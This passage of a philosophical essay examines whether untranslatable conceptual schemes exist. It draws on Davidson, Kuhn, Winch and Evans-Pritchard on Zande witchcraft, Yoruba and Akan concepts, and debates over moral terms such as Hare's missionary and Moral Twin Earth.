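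The case against total failure depends on this step, which is weak. Convention T specifies what a theory of truth for German must contain, but someone who can't supply the translations may still have some idea of what it would be for a German sentence to be true. Sankey imagines a linguist who has learned an untranslatable language, Alien, by living among its speakers. She notices that they will attach a certain word to a sentence exactly when they will assert the sentence itself. "True" works this way in English, since anyone who will say that snow is white will also say that "snow is white" is true. She therefore has good reason to think that the Alien word means "true", even though she can't translate the sentences into English.

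Sankey also finds a tension in Davidson's position. Davidson accepts that we may be unable to translate isolated sentences. But each of those sentences, or its denial, is presumably true, so he too seems to need a notion of truth that extends beyond what we can translate. He could reply that we will be able to talk about such a sentence's truth once we have added some words to English, but if the sentence is true, it was already true before we added them.

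### Ketches, yawls and charity

Davidson then turns to languages that are only partly untranslatable, whose speakers might use the common part to describe their differences. His example involves ketches and yawls, which both have two masts and differ mainly in where the smaller one stands. You see a ketch sail by, and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." He may have mistaken the ketch for a yawl, or he may use "yawl" for the boats you call ketches. If his eyesight is good and he has a clear view, he probably uses the word differently.

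In what Davidson calls radical interpretation, an interpreter faces a wholly unknown language and knows only which sentences a speaker accepts as true. His accepting a sentence depends both on what he means by it and on what he believes, so she can't work out his beliefs without knowing what his words mean, or the meanings without knowing his beliefs. According to Davidson, she can start only by assuming that he is right about most things, as she sees them. Following this principle of charity, she gives his sentences meanings that make them true in the circumstances in which he accepts them, and allows for mistakes she can explain, such as one made in bad light. Davidson thinks interpreters must follow the principle, because they can't identify a mistake until they have matched some of the speaker's sentences with their own. Charity would also supply the shared reference points that Fodor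 and Lepore demanded of anyone who compares belief systems.

The banker can use charity too. Suppose he thinks "riba" means interest, and then hears a jurist apply the word to two men who have just traded dates on the spot. On that translation, the jurist believes somebody charged interest although nobody lent anything. The more charitable reading is that "riba" means something else, and in this case it is also correct.

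Davidson argues that interpreters who have to find agreement in order to interpret at all could never be in a position to judge that other people's concepts or beliefs differ radically from their own. Where a smaller difference remains, no principle or evidence requires them to attribute it to concepts rather than beliefs. For example, one can describe the dispute between Rahman and Usmani over riba as involving two concepts or two opinions about one concept. Davidson concludes that nobody has found an intelligible basis for saying that conceptual schemes are different. He also rejects the view that all speakers share a single scheme, because if we can't intelligibly say that schemes are different, "neither can we intelligibly say that they are one."

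Charity is the most convincing part of the essay, but it leaves more room for difference than Davidson suggests. Sankey argues that historians shouldn't look for as much truth as possible in a scientific theory, because many theories have been profoundly mistaken. An eighteenth-century chemist could be right about candles, furnaces and other everyday things, but wrong in nearly all the beliefs that made him a phlogiston theorist. Similarly, a Christian and an atheist might agree about almost everything they say in a week but disagree about most sentences that mention God. People have so many ordinary beliefs that they can be right about most things and still have very different worldviews.

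### Whether there are any schemes

Some critics, including Michael Forster and Jennifer Case, think Davidson's conclusion goes too far. They argue that schemes could exist even if no two were incommensurable, because two systems of concepts might differ in ways that people can translate or learn. Children, for instance, have different concepts from adults, but they learn adult concepts as they grow up.

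One can defend Davidson on the grounds that he was attacking a narrower idea, which he found mainly in Quine and Kuhn, that two schemes count as different only if nobody can translate between them. If such translation failure makes no sense, it follows directly that a difference between schemes makes no sense either. Elsewhere Davidson sometimes spoke of schemes himself in a harmless sense, and he accepted that cultures and periods differ in ways that outsiders can come to understand with effort.

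This defence saves the argument's logic by weakening its conclusion. People can still use "conceptual scheme" to mean a community's whole system of concepts, and can still say that two communities' schemes differ. Davidson's argument applies only to the claim that this difference makes one community unable to understand the other.

### Nagel's nine-year-olds

Thomas Nagel, in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), took Davidson to hold that whatever exists must be something we could conceive. He called this a form of idealism, because it makes reality depend on human minds. He argued against it with an analogy to people whose mental age stays at nine, who will never grasp some truths that other people can. It seems possible, then, that some beings are as far above us in understanding as we are above them, and have concepts that we could never acquire.

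Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, replies that the analogy explains why Davidson's view seems implausible but doesn't address Davidson's reason for holding it, the argument from Tarski. Edward also offers Davidson a way to answer the charge of idealism. In Edward's example, a child who knows the rules of chess asks why a player has resigned. The players explain that the opponent could force checkmate in four moves. The child knows all the words in the explanation but can't follow it, and tests show that this won't change. People can therefore fail to understand something that their own language can express. So Davidson can accept that superior beings may know truths that we could never understand, while maintaining that our language could state them.

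This answers the charge of idealism, but Nagel's analogy still counts against Davidson's claim about language. Unlike the child at the chessboard, who has all the concepts needed, people with a mental age of nine lack some. If everyone had a mental age of nine, their language would presumably have no way to state a theorem of calculus, and a philosopher among them who reasoned as Davidson does would wrongly conclude that it could state every truth. The analogy gives good reason to think that a wholly or largely untranslatable language is possible. But it relies on a large difference in mental ability, and there is no such difference between human communities, whose children can learn whatever language they grow up with.

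### Kuhn on interpreting and translating

Davidson remarked that Kuhn was brilliant at describing what things were like before a scientific revolution in the language used after it. Whorf had likewise used English to explain what Hopi sentences mean. In a harsher passage that Sankey quotes, Hilary Putnam calls it "totally incoherent" to say that Galileo had incommensurable notions and then describe them at length.

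Kuhn answered both men, as Melogno (2020) recounts, by distinguishing interpretation from translation. Kuhn (1982), in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*, holds that interpreting an older theory in a later language is possible and essential, whereas translating it is neither. In the later paper, he defines translation narrowly, as following a manual that specifies which string of words may replace another in a given context without turning a truth into a falsehood. An interpreter starts with a text that partly makes no sense and learns the language in which it does. For example, the word translated as "motion" in Aristotle's physics covers every change with a starting point and an end point, including recovery from an illness. A historian who reads it as "change of place" will find some of Aristotle's statements absurd, but many of the absurdities go away once he learns the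 wider use.

On this view Quine's linguist is learning a language, as a child does, and she may or may not then be able to translate it. But the previous paragraph explained Aristotle's "motion" in one English sentence, and Davidson could reasonably call that a translation. Kuhn would reply that the historian has added a word to English and has to keep it apart from the ordinary word "motion", because the two sort changes differently. Sankey similarly argues that if a translator has to alter a language before translating into it, he hasn't translated into the language as it was.

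Sankey gives a better answer to the charge of incoherence by arguing that a natural language is larger than any theory its speakers hold. Medieval physicists explained the flight of a projectile by its "impetus". A historian can define this term in English and then show that nobody could define it using the principles of Newton's mechanics. He doesn't contradict himself, because he is writing in English and not in the special vocabulary of Newtonian physics. Likewise, an English writer can explain riba at length and still say, without contradiction, that the vocabulary of a British loan contract has no equivalent for it.

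Much of this dispute goes away if we distinguish substitution from explanation. Substitution means replacing words according to a manual, while explanation means saying in English what a foreign word means, with new vocabulary where necessary. Davidson need not deny that substitution sometimes fails, and Kuhn plainly thinks explanation often succeeds. They still disagree about whether a person could learn to use a language fluently without being able to explain it in their own. Kuhn says philosophers usually take the answer for granted and ought to argue for it. Davidson's argument from Tarski isn't strong enough to rule the possibility out.

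### Local failures

No known human language is wholly untranslatable, though no one has shown that such a language is impossible. Quine admitted that linguists never really start from nothing, because even the most remote people are linked to others by a chain of neighbours who speak some of each other's languages. Translation between human communities fails over particular words, and people can describe these failures because they can translate so much else.

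Kuhn's later account of incommensurability covers only failures of this sort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* traces them to vocabularies that sort the same objects into cross-cutting categories. Riba and interest overlap in this way, so the banker can't turn one concept into the other just by widening or narrowing it. He and the jurist can still agree on how many dates changed hands and on what day, so they can identify which transactions they classify differently.

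The banker has to learn "riba", "loan", "sale" and "gift" together, much as a physics student has to learn "mass" together with "force". If he learns to say "riba" where the jurist does but still thinks of a loan as a product, the jurist's rules about sales and gifts will puzzle him.

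## Learning another worldview without translating it

Kuhn thought a person could become fluent in a concept without being able to translate it. If he was right, anthropologists should be able to do this, because they live among strangers for months or years and try to talk and act as their hosts do. Philosophers have argued most about the British anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard, who lived among the Azande of central Africa in the late 1920s and published *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* in 1937.

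### Witchcraft and the poison oracle

Azande expect witchcraft as much as they expect adultery. When a man falls ill, his neighbours assume that somebody has bewitched him. He may be a witch himself, and he takes many of his neighbours to be witches. Evans-Pritchard found these explanations strange at first, but says he came to apply notions of witchcraft, where they were relevant, "as spontaneously as" the Azande did. He kept a supply of oracle poison and ran his household by the oracle's answers. He still thought there were no witches, so he seems to have become fluent in the concept without endorsing it.

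Azande explain misfortunes by both witchcraft and ordinary causes. If an old granary collapses on people sitting under it, Azande know that termites ate through the supports and that the people were there for the shade. For them, witchcraft explains why it fell just when those people were underneath.

The witch's power comes from an inherited substance in his body. To find out who has bewitched them, Azande consult oracles, and the most important one uses a substance called *benge*. Evans-Pritchard translates benge as "poison". The philosopher Peter Winch (1964), in *Understanding a Primitive Society*, points out that this is misleading, because Azande don't think of benge as Europeans think of poison, and they surround its collection and use with taboos.

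The questioner says which answer a fowl's death will mean, then gives the bird benge and asks a yes-or-no question. He checks the answer on a second fowl, with the meaning of death reversed. In one consultation, a man asks whether someone called Ndoruma put bad medicine on the roof of his hut. The first fowl dies, which means yes. He then asks whether the oracle spoke the truth about Ndoruma, and the second fowl survives, which also means yes.

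Sometimes the two answers conflict, or later events don't fit them. Azande may then say that the benge was bad, that the operator was ritually unclean, or that witchcraft interfered with the oracle. Evans-Pritchard called such ideas "mystical" because they credit things with powers that nobody could observe in them or infer from observation. *Understanding in Philosophical Anthropology* (1970) quotes his remark that Azande explain a conflict between experience and one mystical notion by appealing to another. Quine thought anyone could protect a belief in this way.

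### The contradiction about inheritance

Azande can also look for witchcraft substance in a dead person's intestines, and a family may arrange this to clear its name. The substance passes from father to son, and a clan is a group of people related through the male line. It seemed evident to Evans-Pritchard that if one man is a witch, his whole clan must be too. A few positive results scattered through all the clans would then prove that everyone was a witch, and a few negative ones in the same clans would prove that nobody was.

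Evans-Pritchard reports that Azande see the sense of this argument but don't accept its conclusion. A man with a witch among his dead relatives can say that the relative was illegitimate, but this excuse helps only him and leaves the general problem unsolved. Evans-Pritchard argues that Azande have no theoretical interest in the subject and never have to face the problem in the situations in which they talk about witchcraft.

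Winch argues that the European who presses the contradiction is the one who misunderstands. He borrows an example from Wittgenstein about a game that the starting player can always win by a simple trick. Once somebody points out the trick, people can't go on playing as before, because the game depended on both players trying to win. But Azande who hear about the contradiction do not find that it makes their witchcraft beliefs obsolete. Winch infers that these beliefs were never an attempt at a theory of the world, and that treating them as one is a category mistake. Evans-Pritchard wrote, in a sentence quoted by La Fontaine, that the Zande "actualises these beliefs rather than intellectualises them".

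An old puzzle about heaps gives some support to Winch. Taking one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, so by repeating the step we should still have a heap when one grain is left. Most English speakers who hear this go on talking about heaps without worrying about it, so the Azande are not unusual in refusing to keep applying a rule wherever it leads. But ignoring the heap puzzle doesn't solve it, so the Azande's lack of interest doesn't show that their beliefs are consistent either.

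### Reality inside and outside a language

Winch's defence of the Azande rests on a more general argument about reality. Evans-Pritchard held that Azande reason as logically as Europeans but start from false premises, because scientific notions agree with objective reality and mystical ones don't. Winch replies that people draw the distinction between real and unreal within a language, and that they draw it differently in different activities. *Perennial arguments about intelligibility and rationality* (Sharrock, 2009) illustrates this with everyday uses of "real". A real five-pound note is one that isn't forged, while a real leg is one that isn't artificial. Winch's own example is the biblical story in which God rebukes Job for losing sight of God's reality, which isn't the kind of mistake Job could have corrected with an experiment.

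On this view, Evans-Pritchard judged magic by science's standard of reality and mistook that standard for a neutral one. Lukes reports in *Synopsis of Winch* that Winch says people must be able to check their beliefs against something independent, and that giving this up leads to an extreme relativism. Many critics have therefore misread Winch as a relativist who thinks that whatever a culture believes is true for it. Winch also accepts that every society's standards must include some demand for consistency, but he thinks nobody can tell what counts as consistent in an activity without knowing its point.

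Winch suggests that Zande magic rites may express a recognition that people's lives depend on things they can't control, and may be a way of carrying on when things go wrong. Azande also take practical steps to protect their crops, so he sees no reason to count the rites as an additional, less effective kind of farming. He finds them closer to Christian prayer than to agricultural science. No European category, he says, looks much like the Zande category of magic, so Europeans have to extend their own understanding to make room for it. On this advice, learning a concept that one can't translate takes more than finding the nearest English word.

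### Replies to Winch

Winch was partly answering the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who in 1962 had discussed the Zande belief that certain rites affect the community for the better. If disaster follows a rite, Azande can always say that somebody present had evil thoughts, so in practice nothing refutes the belief. MacIntyre thought a person could hold it rationally only where nobody practised science or technology, which give people their criteria for whether something works. Winch objected that this assumes Azande mean by "affects" what an engineer means. Even in English, "what made John get married" needs a different kind of answer from "what made the plane crash".

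MacIntyre replied in 1967 with an argument about translation. King James VI of Scotland believed in witches, and a modern sceptic says that there are none. If the sceptic isn't denying what James asserted, then "there are witches" in the sceptic's English doesn't translate what James said. So if we can translate what Azande say about witches, we can also contradict it. But this doesn't help with a concept we have learned and can't translate. With such a concept, Evans-Pritchard would have had to contradict his hosts in Zande, by telling them that nobody has witchcraft substance. Winch's argument doesn't show that Azande would have failed to understand him.

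Mounce (1973), in an article also called *Understanding a Primitive Society*, accepts that there is no standard of reality outside all language. He thinks this proves only that magic *may* have a standard of its own, and that we still have to look at the practice to see whether it makes sense. Mounce thinks Winch mostly skips this step because he assumes that a practice on which a whole society rests can't be senseless. Wittgenstein said something similar about language games, the various ways people use words, but his examples, such as giving an order or talking about pain, occur in practices of every kind. The idea of bringing one thing about by doing another belongs to cookery as much as to science or witchcraft, so a practice can distort it.

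Mounce then turns to the second fowl and asks why anyone would check the oracle if its answers weren't meant to be true. The procedure closely resembles questioning a witness who says that Ndoruma did it. He may be lying, so a prudent person looks for a way to test him. Azande also wouldn't need to explain the oracle's failures if they didn't think it had failed. Mounce contrasts this with a scene in Tolstoy in which tribesmen, trapped by Russian cavalry, sing a death lament and tie themselves together. They are preparing to die, and nothing that happens afterwards could show that they got it wrong.

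Winch has an answer for many consultations. If the oracle warns a man against a journey, he stays at home, and nobody finds out what would have happened. But the question about the roof concerns something Ndoruma either did or didn't do, and a neighbour might have seen him. So a European can understand and dispute the claims in this part of the practice without any new category. Winch's reading fits the contradiction about inheritance better than it fits the oracle.

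In *Professor Winch on safari* (1993, first published in 1976), the anthropologist Robin Horton complained that the philosophers who criticised Winch hadn't looked closely enough at his ethnographic sources or at how he reasoned from them. Horton had long argued that traditional African religious thought resembles scientific theory because both explain everyday events by unseen things behind them. Lagerspetz and Ahlskog, in *Sixty-Five Years of an Idea*, still side with Winch and deny that belief in witchcraft is a primitive substitute for science. The two readings can both be true, since a person can use one consultation both to find out who harmed him and to come to terms with the harm.

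Mounce also denies that understanding a belief means finding it reasonable. Suppose you stick a pin through the eye in a drawing of your mother, and she soon begins to go blind. Mounce thinks few people could avoid feeling, if only for a moment, that they had caused it. The idea is absurd, but anyone who has felt its pull can understand how somebody might believe it. This explains how a belief in magic might start. But feeling that pull doesn't make anyone fluent in a magical worldview, since they still wouldn't know when to consult an oracle or how to interpret a conflicting answer.

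### A second first language

MacIntyre later moved closer to the view that standards of reasoning belong to particular communities. In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), he treats rationality as "a concept with a history". He uses "tradition" to mean a long-running argument in which people develop a body of shared beliefs, texts and practices. In a passage reprinted by Mars Hill Audio, he says that understanding another tradition means trying to describe it as an adherent would, in the best terms one has.

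Those terms may not be good enough. MacIntyre thought a person then has to learn the other tradition's language as a child would, by living in it, until it becomes a "second first language". Someone with two first languages can tell from inside each what he can say in one but not in the other.

*More about MacIntyre* (2006) recounts MacIntyre's example of a person in Ireland in 1700 who belongs to both the native Irish community and the community of English plantation owners. He calls the same place Doire Columcille, "St Columba's oak grove", when he is with the Irish and Londonderry when he is with the English. The Irish name refers to a place that has been the saint's since 546. The English name applies only to the settlement founded in the seventeenth century, and in MacIntyre's view people who use it take for granted that the settlers had a right to be there and to name the place in English.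 Both names could mark the same spot on a map, but the bilingual speaker can't swap one for the other without changing what he commits himself to.

The example illustrates failed substitution well but failed explanation poorly, since an English reader needs only a few sentences to see what the Irish name implies. MacIntyre could answer that the reader has learned *about* the name but still can't use it as the Irish did. To do that, the reader would have to speak as a member of a community that traces the place back to the saint. Philosophers usually use words like "chaste" and "cruel" to discuss how far an outsider can do this without sharing the community's values.

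MacIntyre argues that people can have a reason to move from one tradition to another, even if each has its own standards, because a tradition can fail by its own standards. Its members may find that their methods no longer settle the questions they care about and only produce new disagreements. He calls this an epistemological crisis. To get out of it, they need new ideas that solve the problems, explain why the old ideas couldn't, and keep enough of the old beliefs for the tradition to count as the same one. Sometimes they can't find such ideas themselves, but those who have learned a rival tradition's language may find that the rival's ideas explain why their own tradition broke down. They then have a reason, by their own standards, to admit that the rival is superior.

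MacIntyre's account of how people change their minds about large matters is sensible, but it works only if they recognise that their beliefs are failing. When an oracle fails, the Azande explain the failure by witchcraft or bad benge, and when a visitor points out a contradiction, they lose interest. People who can explain failures so easily may never have a crisis, and then MacIntyre's test can't be used to judge their tradition.

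Peña (2019), in *Alasdair Agonistes*, raises a different difficulty. We must tell traditions apart before we can judge them, and Peña argues that how we divide them already depends on our own scheme. He compares this to a problem in classifying living things. Sunni law, for instance, could count as one tradition or four. If it is one, the Hanafi and Shafi'i jurists who disagree about trading eggs are arguing within a shared tradition. If they belong to separate traditions, each side needs to learn the other's language before it can judge.

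### Knowing in Yoruba, truth in Akan

Philosophers who work in two languages have tried to show in detail where standard translations go wrong. In *Knowledge, Belief and Witchcraft* (1986), Barry Hallen and J. Olubi Sodipo examined the Yoruba words that bilingual dictionaries give for "know" and "believe". They discussed these words in Nigeria with a group of *onisegun*, specialists in traditional medicine, and used Quine's doubts about translation to frame the study.

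According to Hallen and Sodipo, the onisegun use *imo*, usually translated as "knowledge", for what a person has witnessed himself and recognised as true. What he accepts from other people, however reliable they are, is *igbagbo*, usually translated as "belief". He may be able to turn *igbagbo* into *imo* by checking it himself. An English speaker will say that she knows the date of a battle from a book. If a translator writes that an onisegun "believes" there was a battle, the onisegun will sound doubtful, when he may only be reporting that he wasn't there.

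The distinction counts against the old charge that traditional thinkers accept whatever their elders tell them, since the onisegun's standard for knowledge is stricter than the ordinary English one. In a passage that Winch quotes, the anthropologist Evans-Pritchard admits that he understands little of what makes rain fall and accepts what everyone in his society accepts, so by the onisegun's standard he had igbagbo about the rain.

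Hallen and Sodipo also looked at *aje*, the Yoruba word translated as "witch". The onisegun described an aje as a person of unusual powers who might use them for good. Two African words translated as "witch" or "witchcraft" may therefore differ a good deal from each other as well as from the English word.

Kwasi Wiredu, a Ghanaian philosopher, made a similar study of his own first language in *The Concept of Truth in the Akan Language* (1985). Dictionaries give the Akan word *nokware* for "truth", but Wiredu says it means truthfulness, the opposite of lying. Akan speakers say that a statement "is so" when they mean that it is true in the sense that interests philosophers. They use the same phrase to express "fact", which in Akan is "what is so".

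The correspondence theory of truth holds that a statement is true if it corresponds to a fact. In Akan, the theory comes out as roughly "a statement is so if it is so", which nobody would dispute or learn anything from. Wiredu concluded that some philosophical problems depend on the language in which people state them. The question of how truth is related to fact arises for English speakers because English has a separate word for each. Other problems don't depend on language in this way. Akan and English speakers can both ask what it is for something to be so, or what entitles a person to claim that it is.

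Wiredu's argument shows that a correct translation of a sentence may not raise the same problem as the original. It doesn't show that Akan speakers can't understand the correspondence theory, since Wiredu, an Akan speaker himself, understood it very well. Nor does it show that the theory is empty in English, where a philosopher might have good reasons to distinguish statements from the facts that make them true. But anyone who thinks the relation between truth and fact is a puzzle for everyone should first try stating it in a few other languages.

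### Stronger and weaker languages

Talal Asad, an anthropologist, argued in *The Concept of Cultural Translation in British Social Anthropology* (1986) that the two languages in a translation are rarely on equal terms. English and French have richer states and more universities behind them, and most of the knowledge that people elsewhere want to acquire. When translators have to change one language to fit the other, Asad argued, they usually change the weaker one. A good translator would change the stronger language instead, which would cause English readers some discomfort.

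The word "witchcraft" is an example of the bending he had in mind. Winch observes that European ideas of magic depend on the orthodox ideas they depart from, so nobody could understand a black mass without knowing about the real one. The English word therefore suggests something deviant and sinister, whereas Zande witchcraft is an everyday matter and doesn't depart from any orthodox religion. English readers start with the wrong associations, and Evans-Pritchard needs pages to correct them.

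Asad also pointed out that translations from European languages have changed Arabic since the early nineteenth century. Present-day Arabic has an ordinary word for bank interest, *fa'ida*, which literally means "benefit". A modern jurist can ask whether fa'ida is riba, which makes them sound like two separate things. If older Arabic had no such neutral word for a charge on a loan, part of the modern dispute about riba may come from the influence of European languages.

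Translation is still possible. Asad's claim is about what translators tend to do and who has to adapt, and some translators resist the tendency. The two in Benazeer's sample who left "riba" in Arabic made their English readers adapt by learning the Arabic term.

### Checking a bilingual's report

MacIntyre's theory relies heavily on people with two first languages, because only they can say what fails to translate. A reader who knows only English can still partly check what they say. One good translation would refute the claim that something cannot be said in English, but no number of failed attempts would prove it, because the claim covers every possible English sentence. So the reader can propose translations and ask a bilingual speaker for a case that each one gets wrong. If he proposes "interest" for riba, the speaker will bring up the dates, and if he adds the dates, the speaker will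 bring up the eggs. The reader may end up with half a page of English that sorts cases correctly. The speaker would then have been right that English has no word for riba, but wrong that English cannot express the concept.

Researchers can also ask people who speak only the other language about particular cases. Hallen and Sodipo's account implies that an onisegun will refuse to count the contents of a school textbook as imo, and another researcher could check this by asking one. Asking farmers and traders too would help, because the onisegun are medical specialists and may be stricter about such words than their neighbours are.

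J. T. Bedu-Addo, another bilingual philosopher who wrote on truth in Akan, disputed Wiredu's account of nokware. Speaking the language from childhood evidently doesn't settle such questions, although it gives both sides plenty of examples to argue from.

Asad's point about unequal languages implies that bilinguals are imperfect witnesses on translation. Those who write for English readers have usually studied in English for years, and may now use their first language in ways that match English. They would then find translation easier than their grandparents would have. A writer who has built a career on explaining a distant people is instead tempted to make them sound stranger than they are.

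Philosophers learned about the Azande mostly from one observer, Evans-Pritchard. Sharrock notes that Winch had no first-hand experience of Zande life and had to depend on the facts in Evans-Pritchard's book. The Azande who lived near Evans-Pritchard could have judged whether he consulted the oracle properly, but probably few of them could have read his English account of it.

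## Whether "good" and "ought" mean the same in every community

"Riba" and the Zande word for witchcraft are hard to translate because their meanings depend on many local beliefs. "Good" and "ought" look easier to translate. They express thin concepts, which evaluate something while hardly describing it, so a person seems to need few of a worldview's beliefs to have them. If people with different worldviews share any moral concepts, they probably share these. But communities praise very different people and acts, so a translator can't establish that a foreign word means "good" by checking that its speakers apply it to the same things English speakers call good.

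### Hare's missionary

In *The Language of Morals* (1952), the British philosopher R. M. Hare imagined a missionary who lands on an island of cannibals and finds that they, like him, use the word "good" as a general term of praise. The missionary applies it to people who are meek and gentle, while the islanders apply it to people who are bold and burly and "collect more scalps than average". They find his choices odd, but they know that he is commending the people he calls good. Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, distance themselves from the story's stereotype of native peoples. Hare could have made the same point with the duelling officer and the Quaker merchant arguing about who is a good man.

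In Hare's example, a missionary denies that scalp collectors are good, and islanders insist that they are. Hare thought the two sides plainly disagree, and concluded that they mean the same thing by "good", which both use to commend. If the word's meaning depended on what people apply it to, the missionary's "good" would mean, among other things, "doing no murder", and the islanders' would mean something like "productive of maximum scalps". Both sides could then be right, and they wouldn't be disagreeing. Hare's view is a form of non-cognitivism, which explains the meaning of a moral word by the attitude a speaker expresses with it.

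Davidson could accept Hare's translation of the islanders' word as "good", provided that the islanders are right about most other things. His principle of charity seems to favour "good at taking scalps", because that makes the islanders' sentences come out true. If the missionary translates the word as "good", he has to think them wrong about nearly everyone they praise. But charity applies to a whole language, and a translation also has to make sense of what people do. If the islanders honour the people they call by this word and want their children to be like them, "good at taking scalps" doesn't explain why.

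The philosopher Folke Tersman approaches the issue by asking when we should use our ethical words to translate the words of people whose language we don't know. On Hare's view, it doesn't matter whether they apply their words to the same acts as we do, or what non-moral reasons they have for applying them.

### Boyd's account

Hare's answer is unattractive to moral realists, who hold that there are moral facts largely independent of anyone's attitudes or conventions. In *How to be a Moral Realist*, Boyd (1988) tried to find a place for such facts in the natural world, drawing on Putnam's externalism about words like "water". People talked about water for thousands of years before anyone knew that it was H2O, and they couldn't have learned this from a definition. Boyd thought "good" might similarly refer to a natural property that nobody can identify from the word's meaning.

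Boyd's view would answer an argument G. E. Moore made in 1903. Moore argued that whatever natural property someone offers as the definition of "good", a competent speaker can still sensibly ask whether things with that property are good. Boyd can agree and still hold that "good" refers to a natural property, because water was H2O even when people could sensibly ask whether it was.

Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, quote Boyd's account of what makes a word refer to something. A term refers to a kind of thing if causal mechanisms tend to make what people say with the term approximately true of that kind over time. The mechanisms include ways of recognising easy cases, the teaching of mostly true beliefs, and deference to experts. Boyd says that the kind then "regulates" the use of the term. Horgan and Timmons take him to be committed to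 two claims about every moral term:

- There is exactly one natural property that causally regulates how human beings use the term.
- The term refers to that property, and would refer to it even when people talk about merely possible situations.

David Brink, another realist, suggested that people, acts and policies have this property, and so are good, in so far as they contribute to human survival, needs, wants and distinctive capacities. If Brink and Boyd are both right, people have slowly learned what helps human beings flourish, and their use of "good" has come to follow it.

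The account explains many disagreements well. Two people can have very different theories of goodness and still both be talking about goodness, just as two physicists can have very different theories of electrons and still both be talking about electrons. For Hare's islanders, Boyd's answer depends on what causally regulates their word. If human flourishing regulates it, however badly, then they and the missionary are talking about the same property and one side is mistaken. If success in war regulates it, the islanders may be right about a different property.

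### Moral Twin Earth

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons argue that Boyd's account gives the wrong answer in cases of this second sort. Their best-known example is Moral Twin Earth, named after Putnam's Twin Earth. A visitor from Earth who learns the chemistry of Putnam's planet will stop translating the local word as "water", and no disagreement will remain.

Moral Twin Earth has the same chemistry as Earth but a different morality. People there have words spelled "good" and "right", and much the same social institutions as people on Earth. Suppose that a consequentialist theory, which judges acts by their results, describes the property that regulates how people on Earth use "right". Everyone on Earth would accept this theory if they made their beliefs as informed and coherent as possible. On Moral Twin Earth, a deontological theory, which forbids some acts even when they have the best results,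 describes the regulating property, and everyone there would accept that theory after the same kind of reflection.

Suppose an Earthling and a Twin Earthling stand on the footbridge above the runaway trolley. The Earthling says it would be right to push the man off, and the Twin Earthling says it would not. On Boyd's account, the two use "right" for different properties, just as they use "water" for different substances, so both may be speaking the truth. They contradict each other no more than two people who say "the president is a crook" and "the president is not a crook" about the presidents of different countries.

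Horgan and Timmons think this conclusion conflicts with common sense. If the two peoples met, learned each other's languages and lived together, they would surely translate each other's moral words and argue about morality. Horgan and Timmons call Boyd's account chauvinistic because it ties the meaning of a word too closely to how one group happens to use it. They compare it to a theory of mind on which Martians have no beliefs because their psychology differs from ours in some details.

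Boyd might reply that the same property regulates the word on both planets and that one planet has a worse theory of that property. Horgan and Timmons rule this out by stipulation. That is legitimate in a thought experiment, but a realist can then doubt whether human communities ever differ in the way the experiment requires.

Horgan and Timmons also give a human case. Putnam describes a colleague, whom they identify as Robert Nozick, who thinks that government spending on welfare is morally impermissible and even that public schools are wrong. Putnam rejects Nozick's premise that the right to property is absolute. Both men had thought about the matter for years, and Horgan and Timmons find it desperate to insist that more reflection would make them agree. If different properties regulate their uses of "wrong", Boyd has to say that two American philosophers mean different things by the word.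 *Normative realism*, an article on Boyd's account, raises a similar worry that people who disagree deeply may not be picking out the same property.

Putnam and Nozick's disagreement is weaker evidence that "wrong" varies in meaning than the example of the two planets. The mechanisms by which Boyd thinks a property regulates the use of a word are mostly social, and Putnam and Nozick learned "wrong" from overlapping communities. The same property could therefore regulate how both of them use the word, even if they never agree. For a similar reason, Burge's patient was talking about arthritis despite his mistake. The difficulty with this comparison is that the patient would accept his doctor's correction, while neither philosopher would have accepted the other's.

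A realist could also hold that common-sense truisms about morality determine what moral words refer to. Earthlings and Twin Earthlings would then share moral concepts, because they accept the same truisms. But Horgan and Timmons argue that the truisms nobody disputes are too few to single out one property.

### Whether to trust the intuition

Some philosophers have accepted that people with different moral standards don't really contradict each other. A. J. Ayer's theory of moral language faced an early version of this problem, and he conceded that "one really never does dispute about questions of value". According to *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (2014), several critics of Horgan and Timmons likewise recommend accepting that the two peoples in their Moral Twin Earth thought experiment do not disagree, even if our intuitions suggest otherwise.

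Dowell (2014), in *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth*, gives a reason to distrust intuitions about what moral words mean on Moral Twin Earth. Speakers' judgments about meaning are good evidence because speakers are competent in their language. But nobody is competent in the language of Moral Twin Earth, since nobody speaks it. An English speaker who feels sure that its word "right" means the same as the English word is therefore guessing.

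Horgan and Timmons treat intuitions about meaning as fallible evidence, much as linguists treat judgments about grammar. This comparison helps Dowell, because linguists ask Zande speakers what is grammatical in Zande. An English speaker on Moral Twin Earth could report, in English, that pushing the man would be right, but he couldn't tell from his knowledge of English whether the locals were denying that same claim.

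Dowell's objection is strong when the language is imaginary, but many bilinguals can say how moral words in real languages compare. The objection also doesn't address the conflict in the footbridge case. One person is about to push and the other wants to stop him, so they are in conflict however anyone translates their words.

### Disagreement without shared meaning

David Plunkett and Tim Sundell explain how people can disagree even when they mean different things by the same words. Hare, like Horgan and Timmons, reasons that if two people really disagree, they must share a meaning. Plunkett and Sundell accept this reasoning for what they call canonical disputes, in which what the speakers literally say conflicts, but they argue that many real disputes are not canonical.

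Two doctors may agree completely about an addict's brain and behaviour, while one says that addiction is a disease and the other says it isn't. They may be using "disease" for two different concepts. They still have something worth arguing about, because the word affects whom people blame and what insurers pay for. Plunkett and Sundell call such an exchange a metalinguistic negotiation, in which speakers use a word differently and each argues for his own use of it, often without noticing.

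On this analysis, the missionary and the islanders could refer to different properties with "good", and each side could be trying to get the other to use the word its way. Boyd could say the same about Moral Twin Earth. Plunkett and Sundell claim that this explanation is plausible enough that no one can move quickly from "they disagree" to "they mean the same thing", not that it fits every moral dispute. They are right, so Moral Twin Earth no longer refutes Boyd on its own.

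The analysis is weaker as an explanation of what moral disagreement is. Marques argues in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* that such negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for real disputes about value. The missionary's story supports the claim that they aren't necessary. He already opposed taking scalps when he landed, so he disagreed with the islanders before they had a word to negotiate over. Plunkett and Sundell can allow for this because they treat disagreement as a conflict between attitudes, which people who never speak to each other can have. But then the conflict of attitudes explains the disagreement, and the negotiation is only one way of expressing it.

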